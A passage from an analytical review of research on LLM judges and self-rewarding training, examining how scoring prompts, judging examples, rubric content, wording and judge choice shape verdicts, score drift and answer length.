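The choice of prompt changed accuracy by 38.5 points and the examples changed it by 13.6, but the ratio between these figures doesn't measure the relative importance of the prompt's text, because a better rival prompt would have shrunk the first figure and a different set of examples would have changed the second. The effect of the examples also depends on the measure. With them, Spearman correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.28, and the share of requests with a perfectly matched ranking rose from 10.1 to 13.1 percent.

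A better test of the judging examples is to train without them. Yuan and colleagues reran the loop from the model that had never seen them, using the same scoring prompt and the same number of new requests. The model sometimes failed to give a usable score, and the scores it did give typically converged on 4. Since tied answers produce no preference pair, the first round gave only 541 pairs, compared with 3,964 in the main experiment, and the second gave 429, compared with 6,942. The resulting models improved on their starting point but performed far worse than those trained on the judging examples.

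So the designers' text could start the process alone, but it produced very little training data. A model that is unsure would plausibly default to 4, which fits any decent answer with slight room for improvement. The examples may have helped mainly by breaking this habit, because Yuan and colleagues had discarded some of those with the most common score. Or they may have taught the model something about which answers people prefer. Training a second model on verdicts with the same spread of scores, but without the filter for human agreement, could help separate these explanations. If that model also produced thousands of pairs, human preferences probably had little effect on the number of pairs. Comparing the two models' pairwise accuracy would then show how much the human rankings had added to the quality of those pairs.

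Accuracy kept rising in later rounds, to 81.7 percent, although the model got no new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, and therefore at following the scoring prompt. That is plausible, but three points is a small gain on a test of this size, and a later rerun with a different model didn't reproduce it.

### How later projects reused the prompt

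That rerun comes from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which applied the same scoring prompt to Llama 3 8B, a newer and much smaller model, after training it on the judging examples from the original project. In the paper's baseline, which was ordinary self-rewarding training with an added length control, agreement with human rankings was 63.2 percent before the first round, 64.1 percent after the second and 61.5 percent after the fourth. The prompt therefore does not guarantee the steady improvement that Yuan and colleagues saw.

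Three more projects made small changes to the text but did not fix the second criterion. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept the five criteria word for word but rewrote the closing instructions, which now require a score between 0 and 5 and no longer mention web search. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the full text, including the mention of web search, and added a short instruction to be a helpful and precise evaluator. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) removed the phrase about web search and little else.

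The judges used almost the same five criteria, but their training varied far more than the prompt text did, so each applied the criteria differently. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, write the judging examples and kept those that matched the ratings in an existing dataset. Zhou and colleagues used scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, filtered by human preferences. Chen and colleagues used no judging examples because their models had already been through preference training and could follow the scoring instructions.

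Zhou and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, since they trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, with the same prompt and the same kind of judging examples. One started from the plain pretrained model, and the other from a version its makers had already trained to follow instructions. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, the first judge was right about 50 percent of the time and the second about 60 percent, excluding ties. Random guessing would also be right half the time, so the weaker model could hardly apply the standard in the five-point prompt.

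Wang and colleagues replaced self-scoring in the training loop with scoring by Auto-J, a ready-made judge model. Llama 3.1 8B ended up about as good with the 6-billion-parameter version of Auto-J as when it scored itself, and clearly better with the 13-billion version. The experiment doesn't establish whether the improvement came from a better standard or from greater skill in applying one, but it does show that the outcome of training depended on the judge as well as on the requests and the method.

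### Longer answers under a rule against padding

During the original training, the model's answers to a set of test questions grew from an average of 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. This suggests that the prompt's wording failed to control the scores, since the fifth criterion rules out extraneous information. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the fourth criterion rewards comprehensive answers and the early answers may have been too short. Yuan and colleagues say the known link between length and estimated quality needs more study.

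Reruns with nearly the same prompt show how much the growth depends on the model.

| Project | Model | Rounds of self-rewarding | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 2 | 1,092 | 2,552 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 3 | 965 | 1,192 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 3 | 1,549 | 2,871 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 1,324 | 1,882 |

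The projects used different requests and amounts of data, so comparisons between them are rough. But the two Mistral models went through the same procedure, and one grew by 24 percent and the other by 85 percent.

For the second of these, Zhou and colleagues also have evidence that much of the extra length did not improve the answers. They had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the model's answers and its own. The model's win rate rose from 16.1 to 28.4 percent over three rounds. After a statistical correction for length, it rose from 23.5 to 26.7 percent after one round, then fell to 24.0. GPT-4 Turbo itself tends to favor long answers, so the uncorrected gain partly reflects a preference that isn't in the scoring prompt.

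Chen and colleagues found no bias toward long answers in their prompted judges. They looked for the penalty per character that would make winning and losing answers as similar in length as possible, and for these judges it was zero. This counts against the idea that the five criteria inevitably favour length. More likely, some judges are already biased toward long answers and the fifth criterion is too weak to correct this.

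*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* dealt with the problem without changing the prompt. Its software picks the shortest of the answers scored near the top as the winner and the longest of those scored near the bottom as the loser. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how close to the top or bottom a score must be. If the scores for one request run from 3.0 to 4.5 and the setting is 0.4, any answer with at least 3.9 can win. A short answer with 3.9 then beats a long one with 4.5, which overrides the judge by 0.6 points. With this rule, average length stayed close to 2,000 characters through four rounds. The designers got the brevity they wanted from the selection rule rather than from the sentence in the prompt that requires it.

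### How scores drift while the prompt stays fixed

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* mainly aimed to improve the judge during training. The model takes on a third role, as a meta-judge. Given an answer and two verdicts it wrote on that answer earlier, it picks the verdict that follows the scoring text more accurately. Its prompt includes a full copy of the five criteria. The meta-judge's choices become preference pairs, which are used to train the model to write better verdicts. This training took place in the first two of the four rounds.

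To see how the judge changed, the researchers had successive versions of it score the same answers, all written by the original Llama 3 model. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. The answers and the scoring prompt stayed the same, so the increase had to come from the judge's weights or from chance.

The meta-judge seems to be the cause. It chose the verdict with the higher score in 63 percent of cases in the first round and almost 98 percent in the second. Training on those choices taught the judge to favor high scores. The five criteria appeared in both prompts throughout but did not prevent this. The meta-judge also became much more likely to pick whichever verdict came first, especially when both gave the same score.

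The judge also began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the scheme adds up whole points. This is good evidence that it was no longer counting criteria, if it ever had been. The fractions were still somewhat useful, because they separated answers that would otherwise have tied near the top.

Raising every score equally would not change the preference pairs. But scores are capped at 5, so a rise in the average from 4.1 to 4.7 shrinks the room above the typical answer from 0.9 points to 0.3. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that this crowding made it harder for the judge to distinguish between answers. It is less clear that the judge's ranking of answers got worse. Its agreement with human rankings fell from 63.2 to 57.7 percent after the first round, rose to 66.6 percent after the second and ended at 63.0 percent after the fourth, about where it started. These figures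 come from a judge that trained on its own evaluations of its judgments, and the upward drift in scores might be much weaker in the original loop, where the model trains only on answers.

Even when the judge stays the same, the five-point prompt can produce smaller score differences as the answers change. Wang and colleagues took the winning and losing answers from each round of ordinary self-rewarding training and had GPT-4o mini, a fixed outside model, score them with the prompt. The average gap between winners and losers shrank ninefold over four rounds. Because the judge was fixed, the answers must have become more alike. Wang and colleagues show mathematically that DPO learns less from such pairs, because the changes that would make the winner more likely and the loser less likely nearly cancel out. They keep the gap wide without a new prompt by taking losing answers from the original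 model when those score lower.

### Two scores from the same model

A model trained with DPO contains a second way of scoring answers, one that uses no judging text. Because DPO makes preferred answers likelier relative to a frozen copy, researchers can run the calculation backwards and treat the change in likelihood as a score:

r(q, a) = β log[π(a | q) / π₀(a | q)]

The symbols have the same meanings as in the first section. Researchers call the result the implicit reward. An answer gets a high score if it has become much more likely than it was under the frozen copy, and no prompt can alter the calculation.

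Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral 7B over three rounds of self-rewarding training and found that the implicit reward and the prompted judge picked different winners in about half of the pairs. If training had given the model one coherent standard, the two methods should mostly have agreed. They disagreed on 49.5, 50.3 and 52.5 percent of newly generated pairs, and on 50.0, 48.6 and 48.3 percent of pairs from the previous round, which the model had just trained on.

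Disagreement about half the time is better evidence that the prompted model is a weak judge than that the designers' standard in the prompt conflicts with a different standard in the model's weights. When prompted to judge, the same kind of model was right only about half the time on RewardBench. If the judge is close to guessing, it will disagree with any other method about half the time, however good that method is.

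The model had just trained to favour the winners in the older pairs, so its implicit reward should usually agree with those labels, which came from the previous version's prompted verdicts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mainly reflects differences between the new version's verdicts and the previous version's. If so, one round of training overturned nearly half of the earlier verdicts, even though the prompt was the same. However, they didn't compare the two versions' verdicts directly, and some of the reversals would have happened anyway because a weak judge is inconsistent from one reading to the next.

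When the two methods agreed, their judgments were more accurate than those of either method alone. Zhou and colleagues used this to build a training method that pushes the two towards the same answer and trains only on pairs where they agree. It raised Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate from 10.8 to 24.9 percent, whereas with ordinary self-rewarding the rate was 10.7 percent both before and after training. Chen and colleagues dropped the judging prompt and ranked answers by the implicit reward, with a penalty for length. After two rounds, their Llama 3 model had a length-corrected win rate of 27.6 percent, compared with 21.8 percent when it scored answers with the five criteria. Win rates fell with both approaches in the third round.

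The success of the implicit reward complicates the claim that the standard comes from the designers' text, because that version of the loop has no such text and training worked better. The standard still came from outside preferences, but through labelled data instead of a written prompt. The models had first trained on a large set of rated answers, and Chen and colleagues mixed some of those back in at every round.

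### Changing the prompt inside the loop

Most of these comparisons change the judge or the training method but keep the same criteria. Zhou and colleagues varied the judging text used in training, but only slightly. For their own method, they replaced the five-point prompt with two general prompts for comparing a pair of answers. Under the first, the judge simply picks the output that is better from a human perspective. The second lists qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and includes a warning against being swayed by length. They used each prompt with the answers in both orders and averaged the four results.

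Repeating the last round without the multiple prompts gave a length-corrected win rate of 23.8 percent instead of 24.9. The difference is too small to mean much, because the uncertainty in a single win rate of this size is about 1.5 points with 805 test questions. The experiment tested whether averaging over wordings helps. Both prompts require a generally good answer, so the model never had a different standard to learn, and the result doesn't show that the prompt's text hardly matters inside the loop.

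Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) changed the scale in *ALMA* because they found that existing examples of judging from 1 to 5 didn't separate answers well enough when there were many of them. They had people rate 4,000 answers from 0 to 10, with a short description for each score, and trained a Llama 3 judge on the ratings. Even then, several good answers would often get a 9. So they averaged all eleven possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, rather than using the single score it wrote. Suppose one answer has a 10 percent chance of an 8, 70 percent of a 9 and 20 percent of a 10, and another has 5, 50 and 45 percent. Both would normally get a 9, but their weighted averages are 9.1 and 9.4.

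This raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 66.9 to 84.6 percent. The model could apparently already distinguish many of these answers, but whole-number scores had hidden the difference. Chen and colleagues suspect a similar problem with the five-point prompt, whose coarse scores may give too weak a signal once most answers are good. Yuan and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging three scores per answer, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* averaged eleven. An experiment on the prompt's content would need a similar correction, because otherwise a new criterion could seem to have no effect when both answers still rounded to 4.

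Researchers could run a fuller test by starting two copies of one model on the same requests and giving their judges prompts that differ in a single requirement, such as whether an answer should end with a question. If the prompt is steering the models, they should differ in that habit after a few rounds of training. In the original project, however, every judging example paired the five criteria with a verdict that matched human rankings, so the model may have learned a fixed way of scoring as well as how to read a rubric. A copy trained on those examples might keep rewarding the same answers after the criteria changed. Training another copy on examples with many different rubrics would show whether the examples or the model caused this.

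## Experiments that change what a rubric asks for

The projects that reused the five-point prompt changed the models, the training examples and the selection rules, but barely changed the criteria. Asgari and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the criteria. They invented 12 cloud systems, each with a short inventory of settings and two planted security problems, and prepared six reports on each system. Two of the six are correct, and each of the other four has a single flaw: it misses a problem, invents one, places one on the wrong resource or exaggerates what an attacker could do. The researchers therefore know which of the 72 reports should pass.

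In one system, anyone on the internet can open a folder of payroll files, and no log records who does. Asgari and colleagues wrote six yes-or-no checks for reports on each system. For this one, the checks cover whether the report identifies the exposed folder, places it in the right storage account, mentions the missing log, treats a harmless public folder as normal, and contains no invented exposures or attacks.

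Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an alternative set of twelve checks from the inventory alone. Several overlap with the hand-written ones, and others require the report to recommend closing the payroll folder, to mention missing safeguards against accidental deletion, and to give a remedy for every finding. With either set, a report passes only if it passes every check. The table gives the percentage of correct reports that passed with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge.

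| | Yes-or-no checklist | One paragraph | Each check scored 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written checks | 95.8 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Twelve model-written checks | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

Both sets of checks caught every flawed report in all three layouts. Changing the judge made little difference either. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus all passed nearly every correct report with the hand-written checklist, but only 0 to 4.2 percent with the model-written one. Each of the 24 correct reports accounts for about 4 percentage points, so changing the judge or layout shifted the result by roughly one report, while swapping the checks changed the verdict on about 22.

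### Why the model-written checks failed correct reports

Requirements outside the task, such as advice on fixing the flaws, lowered the pass rate, and the rule that a report must pass every check compounded the effect. Ten checks that each fail 5 percent of correct reports can bring the pass rate down to about 60 percent. For twelve equally faulty checks to bring it down to 4.2 percent, each would have to fail about 23 percent of correct reports, since 0.768¹² is about 0.042.

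The errors were unevenly spread across the checks. Only 20.8 percent of correct reports passed the four checks that Opus ranked as most important, and only 2.1 percent passed the first eight. When hand-written checks were added instead, the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8 percent, while the share of flawed reports caught rose from 52.1 percent with two checks to 74.0 percent with four and 100 percent with all six. A longer rubric is therefore stricter on good answers only if the extra checks require something that good answers lack.

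Multiplying pass rates also assumes that the verdict on one check doesn't depend on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion may shift with the other criteria it considers at the same time. Asgari and colleagues tested for this by placing the same check in shorter and longer lists. Between 2.1 and 3.5 percent of answers changed, compared with up to 3.2 percent when they reran an identical rubric, so interference was slight in their data.

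The gap between 96 and 4 percent doesn't fairly measure how well people and models write rubrics. The person who wrote the checks by hand knew the planted flaws, and the researchers also decided which reports counted as correct. Opus had only the inventory and a prompt that said the reports covered, among other things, "missing controls", which could reasonably include missing safeguards against deletion. A person given the same prompt might have written some of the same checks.

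The experiment is still a strong test of whether judges apply what a rubric requires. The same judges that passed every correct report without a rubric failed nearly all of them when given the model-written checks, so they were applying requirements they had not imposed before.

A developer could easily overlook such a failure if most reports in the test set are flawed, as is often the case when test sets are built by planting defects. For later experiments, Asgari and colleagues enlarged the collection to 108 reports, 36 of them correct. They also added to each system a weakness that the hand-written checks didn't cover, and included a report that omits it. On this collection, a second set of model-written checks passed 5.6 percent of correct reports and caught 98.6 percent of flawed ones, while the hand-written checks passed 97.2 percent and caught 83.3 percent. On a test set where 90 percent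 of reports are flawed, the model-written checks would be about 89 percent accurate (0.9 × 98.6 + 0.1 × 5.6), and the hand-written checks would look worse at about 85 percent.

### When layout, aggregation and the judge did matter

The second set of model-written checks passed only 2 of the 36 correct reports (5.6 percent), and three rounds in which the model reworded its own checks left the pass rate at that level. Asgari and colleagues then kept the judge's answers but let a report pass if it failed no more than one check. Under that rule, 25 of the 36 passed (69.4 percent), so 23 correct reports had failed exactly one check.

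Allowing one failed check doesn't work for every rubric. In the example with ten slightly faulty checks, it would raise the pass rate from 60 to 91 percent. But often only one good check catches a given flaw. The hand-written rubric for the payroll system caught five flawed reports, and four of them failed only a single check, so they would have passed under the looser rule. The rule helps when a rubric is full of irrelevant requirements because it ignores many of the failed checks, but with a precise rubric those failures are often real flaws.

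Asgari and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked claims that the source didn't support. When Sonnet gave an overall verdict without a checklist, it passed 80.6 percent of the faithful answers. It passed 77.5 percent with three model-written checks, 55.6 percent with six and 41.2 percent with ten. With ten checks, it caught 95.0 percent of the unfaithful answers, only about 7 points more than without a checklist.

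Of the 40 faithful answers to questions, 21 or 22 failed a check that forbids inferences beyond what the source directly supports. One source reports that Oracle's founder stepped down as chief executive and named two successors. The human annotators accepted an answer saying that Oracle has two chief executives because the founder stepped down, but it failed this check.

When these ten checks were written as one paragraph, the judge passed 75 percent of faithful answers. Asgari and colleagues attribute the gain to the judge reading the checks as a whole. The security reports fit that explanation, because the paragraph layout did not improve results for the model-written checks there. Reading a rubric as a whole can change how a judge treats a mild inference, but not whether a recommendation is missing.

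The judges differed most when the rubric was least specific. On the general scale from 1 to 5 with a pass mark of 5, they passed between 12.5 percent (Haiku) and 79.2 percent (Opus) of correct reports. The rubric lists groundedness, completeness and actionability but doesn't define the difference between a 4 and a 5. Moving the pass mark doesn't solve this. Sonnet passed 95.8 percent of reports that missed a problem at a pass mark of 3, 58.3 percent at 4 and none at 5, but at 5 it also failed nearly half the correct reports.

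All three judges were Claude models, so these results can't show that the choice of judge hardly matters in general. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 judgments from open and commercial models, found that replacing a judge can change how the items rank as well as how severe the scores are overall. When the ranking changes, applying the same correction to every new score won't restore the old ones.

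### What happened when models revised the rubrics

Developers often have a model review a rubric for gaps and ambiguities before using it. Asgari and colleagues tried this with the hand-written rubric and with one that Opus had improved after seeing 36 reports labelled as passes or failures. Opus had inferred from the labels that advice was optional, and it had added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. This rubric passed just over 80 percent of correct reports and caught all 12 reports that omitted the unanticipated weakness.

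Each reviser then worked through four rounds without any labels. The table shows where the rubrics ended up, with Sonnet as the judge.

| Reviser | Correct reports passed, starting from the hand-written rubric (97.2%) | Unanticipated omissions caught, starting from the rubric improved with labels (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, two runs | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
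| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Opus, fixed number of checks | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, deleting or merging only | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written rubric became too strict, mainly because the revisers added requirements for advice on fixing the problems. Across the 12 systems, the total number of such checks rose from one to 13 after Opus's revisions, 12 after Haiku's and 11 after Sonnet's. The rubric that had been improved with labels lost its open question. Opus deleted the question in nearly every system, calling it "the vague completeness check" in one note. Sonnet replaced it with a closed list of expected findings. Haiku kept it but, for several systems, added that the inventory contained no further weakness, which practically gave the judge the answer.

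These changes seem to come from a standard the models already had. Three revisers added the same requirement, which random rewriting would not lead them to do, and limiting the number of checks didn't prevent the drift. On RAGTruth, the revisions also reversed most of the effect of human labels. After Opus saw 48 labelled answers, its rubric passed 71.4 percent of faithful answers instead of 42.9 percent, partly because it now allowed small errors in peripheral details. One round of review without labels removed that exemption, and the pass rate fell to 46.4 percent.

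Another repair attempt shows why the model couldn't detect the problem alone. The model wrote 72 test reports, each with an intended verdict, and a judge using its rubric agreed with 71 or 72 of those verdicts in every round. The rubric still passed only 5.6 percent of the real correct reports, because the model had included advice in the test reports it meant to pass.

The review prompt may have caused part of the drift, because it told the model to look for gaps and for flaws that no check would catch. But the prompt can't explain why the additions were so often about advice, or why Opus deleted the one question that covered unforeseen gaps. A model's standard for a good report also seems to depend on its task. As judges without a rubric, the Claude models passed reports that lacked advice, but as rubric writers they required it.

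To find out which checks the revisers had removed, Asgari and colleagues divided responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks it had failed. This is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. If a report fails checks A and B, its verdict changes when the first of them is added to the rubric. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets half the credit for catching a flawed report or half the blame for failing a correct one. Of 186 checks that the revisers deleted, 78 had each been the only check to catch at least one flawed report, and 2 had contributed to failing a correct one.

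Asgari and colleagues then used the labels to screen each proposed edit and barred changes to checks that came from a person or from labelled examples. With both safeguards, 9 of 10 revised rubrics stayed within 5 points of their starting quality on systems that had not been used to decide which edits to accept. This matters for projects such as SIGMA, in which a model writes the rubrics that it later learns from. The judge may follow such a rubric exactly, but the rubric itself can reflect the model's preferences. Those preferences may also vary between models. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had models design their own evaluation criteria, which were consistent within a model but fragmented across models.

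### What the reversed criteria can establish

Bagaria and colleagues found that reversing the criteria changed only 16.8 and 32.2 percent of verdicts, which seems to contradict all this. If the rival claim is right, their judge's verdicts reflected its own assessment of each answer and depended little on the criterion. The full counts for answers written by Gemma and Llama can be used to test that explanation.

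| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 168 | 322 |
| "Violated" both times | 824 | 646 |
| "Satisfied" both times | 8 | 31 |

Answers satisfied both versions of the criterion about as often as chance would predict. Llama's answers satisfied one version in 283 cases and the other in 101. If the two verdicts on an answer were unrelated, about 283 × 101 / 999, or 29 answers, would satisfy both, and 31 did. For Gemma's answers, the expected number was 7 and the actual number was 8. If the judge had a settled view of each answer, the answers it liked should have satisfied both versions much more often than this. If it had followed exactly reversed criteria, no answer would have satisfied both.

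So the counts support neither claim. They fit a judge that usually answered "violated" and whose verdicts were otherwise largely unrelated to each other. They could also fit a judge that followed the text for some criteria and its own view for others, if the two patterns happened to cancel out, but this seems less likely to have happened for both sets of answers.

The leaning towards "violated" may come partly from the answers and criteria used. Gemma and Llama, both small models, probably failed many of the original criteria. Where a reversed criterion was not the exact opposite of the original, some of their answers may have failed both, and two verdicts of "violated" would then be correct.

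When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and reversed the answer, the judge showed no such leaning. It answered "satisfied" both times in 21.7 percent of pairs and "violated" both times in 22.7 percent. It changed its verdict in the expected direction in 37.7 percent and in the wrong direction in 17.8 percent. It was right about 60 percent of the time on each kind of answer, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If the two verdicts were independent, both would be right in 36 percent of pairs, close to the observed 37.7 percent. The judge's weakness therefore explains almost all of this result, and a judge this weak could hardly have passed the other experiment.

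### Changed definitions with stronger judges

In a better test, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*) gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a safety policy and had them classify user requests as safe or unsafe. The basic policy covers five kinds of harm and counts only serious cases as unsafe. In one variant, any mention of self-harm is safe and any mention of sexual content is unsafe. In another, even a neutral mention of a listed topic is unsafe, so a request for resources on self-harm would be too. These variants require different verdicts on the same requests, whereas reversing the numbers on a scale doesn't change its meaning.

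On 779 requests in four languages, the judges changed an average of 5 percent of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15 percent, so they made at most about a third of the required changes. Removing the basic policy changed their accuracy by no more than 0.02, evidently because they already had a similar policy. A developer who tested them only with the basic policy would have found good agreement with the human labels and might have credited the policy's wording for it.

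Inability could still explain the failure to adapt, as it did for Bagaria and colleagues' judge. Alloula and colleagues addressed this by keeping the definitions but replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removing all mention of safety. The judges then made more than twice as many changes in response to the variants. So they could understand the requests and apply much of the new definition, but they did so less when the verdict had a name with a strong meaning from training. This is the best evidence here that a judge has its own standard. The judges still did not fully comply under the neutral labels, so some of the original failure was probably due to inability.

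Another control used an absurd policy under which only ball sports are unsafe. Most judges classified all the requests correctly, but Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya misclassified 15 to 45 percent of the requests that were harmful in the ordinary sense and unrelated to sport. The policy was easy to understand, but these judges often couldn't label a dangerous request as safe, or refused to.

Claude models also followed the security checks almost perfectly, so the difference must be largely due to what the texts required. A model's training gives it strong reasons to treat self-harm as a safety matter, but no strong reason to pass a security report that lacks advice. Alloula and colleagues propose that judges follow a definition less when it conflicts with a firmly trained tendency, and the results with neutral labels support this. If they are right, designers can add an ordinary requirement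 with one sentence but may need much more to override a trained tendency.

Training can also make judges better at following unfamiliar criteria. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 200 principles about matters such as tone, structure and detail, and used 50 of them to test whether reward models would rank the same answers differently under different principles. Existing reward models adapted poorly, while one trained to read and apply a stated principle did much better on new principles. The reference rankings came from agreement among four large models, and two people then checked each ranking. The benchmark therefore partly measures agreement with how those models interpreted a principle, which may differ from what the principle's author meant.

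### Criteria that the rubric leaves out

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models graded essays from the Thai bar exam with parts of the guidance removed. When the researchers withheld the official grading regulation, agreement among the models fell from 0.77 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the average score GPT-5.4 Pro gave rose by 0.87 points. When they withheld the reference answer instead, agreement fell to 0.47. Neither figure shows how far the models would agree with no guidance at all, because the reference answer contains much of the same standard as the regulation and the models always had one of the two.

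Removing a single criterion can have much smaller effects. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) dropped each of five criteria in turn from a rubric for customer-service agents. Accuracy fell from 0.774 to 0.758 without the criterion about fulfilling the request, rose to 0.790 without the one about using tools, and did not change when any of the other three was removed. The published accuracy and agreement figures are consistent with a test of 62 transcripts. If the test was that size, each change amounts to one verdict, which is too little to rank the criteria by importance. A criterion can also seem useless because another covers the same fault, or because the fault never occurs in the test.

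Using Asgari and colleagues' hand-written rubric, the judge caught none of the 12 reports that omitted the unanticipated weakness, although it could see the weakness in the inventory. When asked the open question about other weaknesses, it caught all 12. A strong judge may thus notice a problem and still pass the answer when no criterion covers it.

An open question about completeness doesn't always work so well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could find errors in clinical notes by comparing them with consultation transcripts. Each flawed note had a matching version without the error. Eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 percent when a fact was missing, where guessing would get 50 percent. New wording, extra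 criteria, voting and automatic prompt improvement changed how readily judges reported problems but did not enable them to detect omissions reliably.

Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one did help, since it gave the judge something specific to look for. A procedure with separate steps flagged 24.6 percent of notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of complete notes. A single prompt containing the same procedure flagged 36.9 and 6.2 percent. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions. The contrast with the security reports is probably due in large part to the length of the source. A cloud inventory has half a dozen lines, while the consultations had about 25 to 33 core facts each.

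Models that write rubrics also leave out criteria, sometimes after generating them. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had a model generate criteria for reviewing business contracts and compared them with experts' rubrics of 58 to 73 criteria. The full pool covered 87.6 percent of the experts' criteria, but the top 60 from an automatic ranking covered only 34.9 percent. Selecting 60 by consulting the experts' rubric could have covered the full 87.6 percent.

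The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others in the pool, so it tended to pick several versions of a common requirement and pass over rare ones. The results cover only four tasks, and the model that generated the criteria also decided which ones matched; no human checked its decisions. Still, a gap of more than 50 points suggests that the selection method can determine much of a rubric's content.

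### What judges do where the text is silent

When a rubric leaves something out, a judge may supply its own criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples from strong models. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a filter for copied code because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary precaution, though the rubric didn't require this. Another judge replaced the stated criterion with a general rule about matching languages and rewarded an answer for using English, the language of the request. These are selected errors, so they don't show how often judges do this.

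Vague terms in a rubric also leave decisions to the model. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias, which relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". Political traditions disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate, so the judge model has to choose an interpretation. The score then appears to follow from OpenAI's text, even though the model's interpretation settled the most contested part.

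Designers can settle some comparisons by limiting how much each criterion counts, without fixing exact weights. Pan and colleagues tested this on 30,425 comparisons in which people had judged two answers on four criteria. They required each weight to be between 0.2 and 0.4, with the four weights adding up to 1. If answer A is better on three criteria and B on one, the weights least favourable to A still give it 0.6 against 0.4, so A wins. If A is better on two, B is better on one and they tie on the fourth, A may get only 0.4 against 0.4, so the rule leaves the pair undecided.

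The designers' rule made the trade-off between criteria explicit. It settled 756 more comparisons than requiring a winner to be at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Where people had picked an overall winner, these additional decisions contradicted them 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for the easier cases that the stricter requirement had already settled.

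A strong judge can also leave a conflict between criteria undecided if it is given a rule for such conflicts. GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts when the rubric had no such rule, and in none when Pan and colleagues told it that a winner must not be worse on any criterion. Those conflicts involved simple features such as answer length or the presence of a required word.

The rule worked less well on ordinary answers, which the judge had to assess for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs in which four people agreed that each answer was better on at least one of these criteria, and showed each pair in both orders. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 usable verdicts, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. All of those verdicts were consistent with the rule, given the model's own assessment of each criterion. The models' assessments differed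 from the four people's and contained no conflict for the rule to leave undecided.

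## Experiments that change only wording, order or numbering

Researchers have given dozens of judge models the same criteria in a different order, with letters instead of numerals, or with "accurate" in place of "factually correct", and the scores nearly always changed. Whether this matters depends on how much of the change is random and whether the ranking of the answers changes too.

### Variation with an unchanged prompt

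In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. About half the pairs got nearly unanimous verdicts, but for 28 percent of pairs, more than one verdict in five went against the majority. Both answers in each pair were good, so verdicts would probably vary less on pairs with a clear winner.

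Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the average to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan randomised which answer came first, so some of this apparent noise may come from the order of the answers.

Repeating the comparison helps, but with diminishing returns. A single verdict matched the 50-run majority 86.6 percent of the time. Reaching 90 percent required a majority vote across three runs, and reaching 95 percent required eleven runs.

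Random errors like these weaken the training signal, but over thousands of pairs they mostly don't push the model in any particular direction. In self-rewarding training, however, the judge scores every answer with the same prompt, so if the wording favours one kind of answer, it does so in every round.

### Rewording the instructions

To separate the two kinds of variation, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave each item to a judge four times, twice with each of two wordings. One pair of prompts, for example, asks whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate", and both require a yes or no. The cost of rewording is then

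Δ = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between repeats of one wording

If a judge gives the same verdict 96 percent of the time when the prompt is repeated unchanged and 90 percent of the time when its wording changes, Δ is −6 percentage points.

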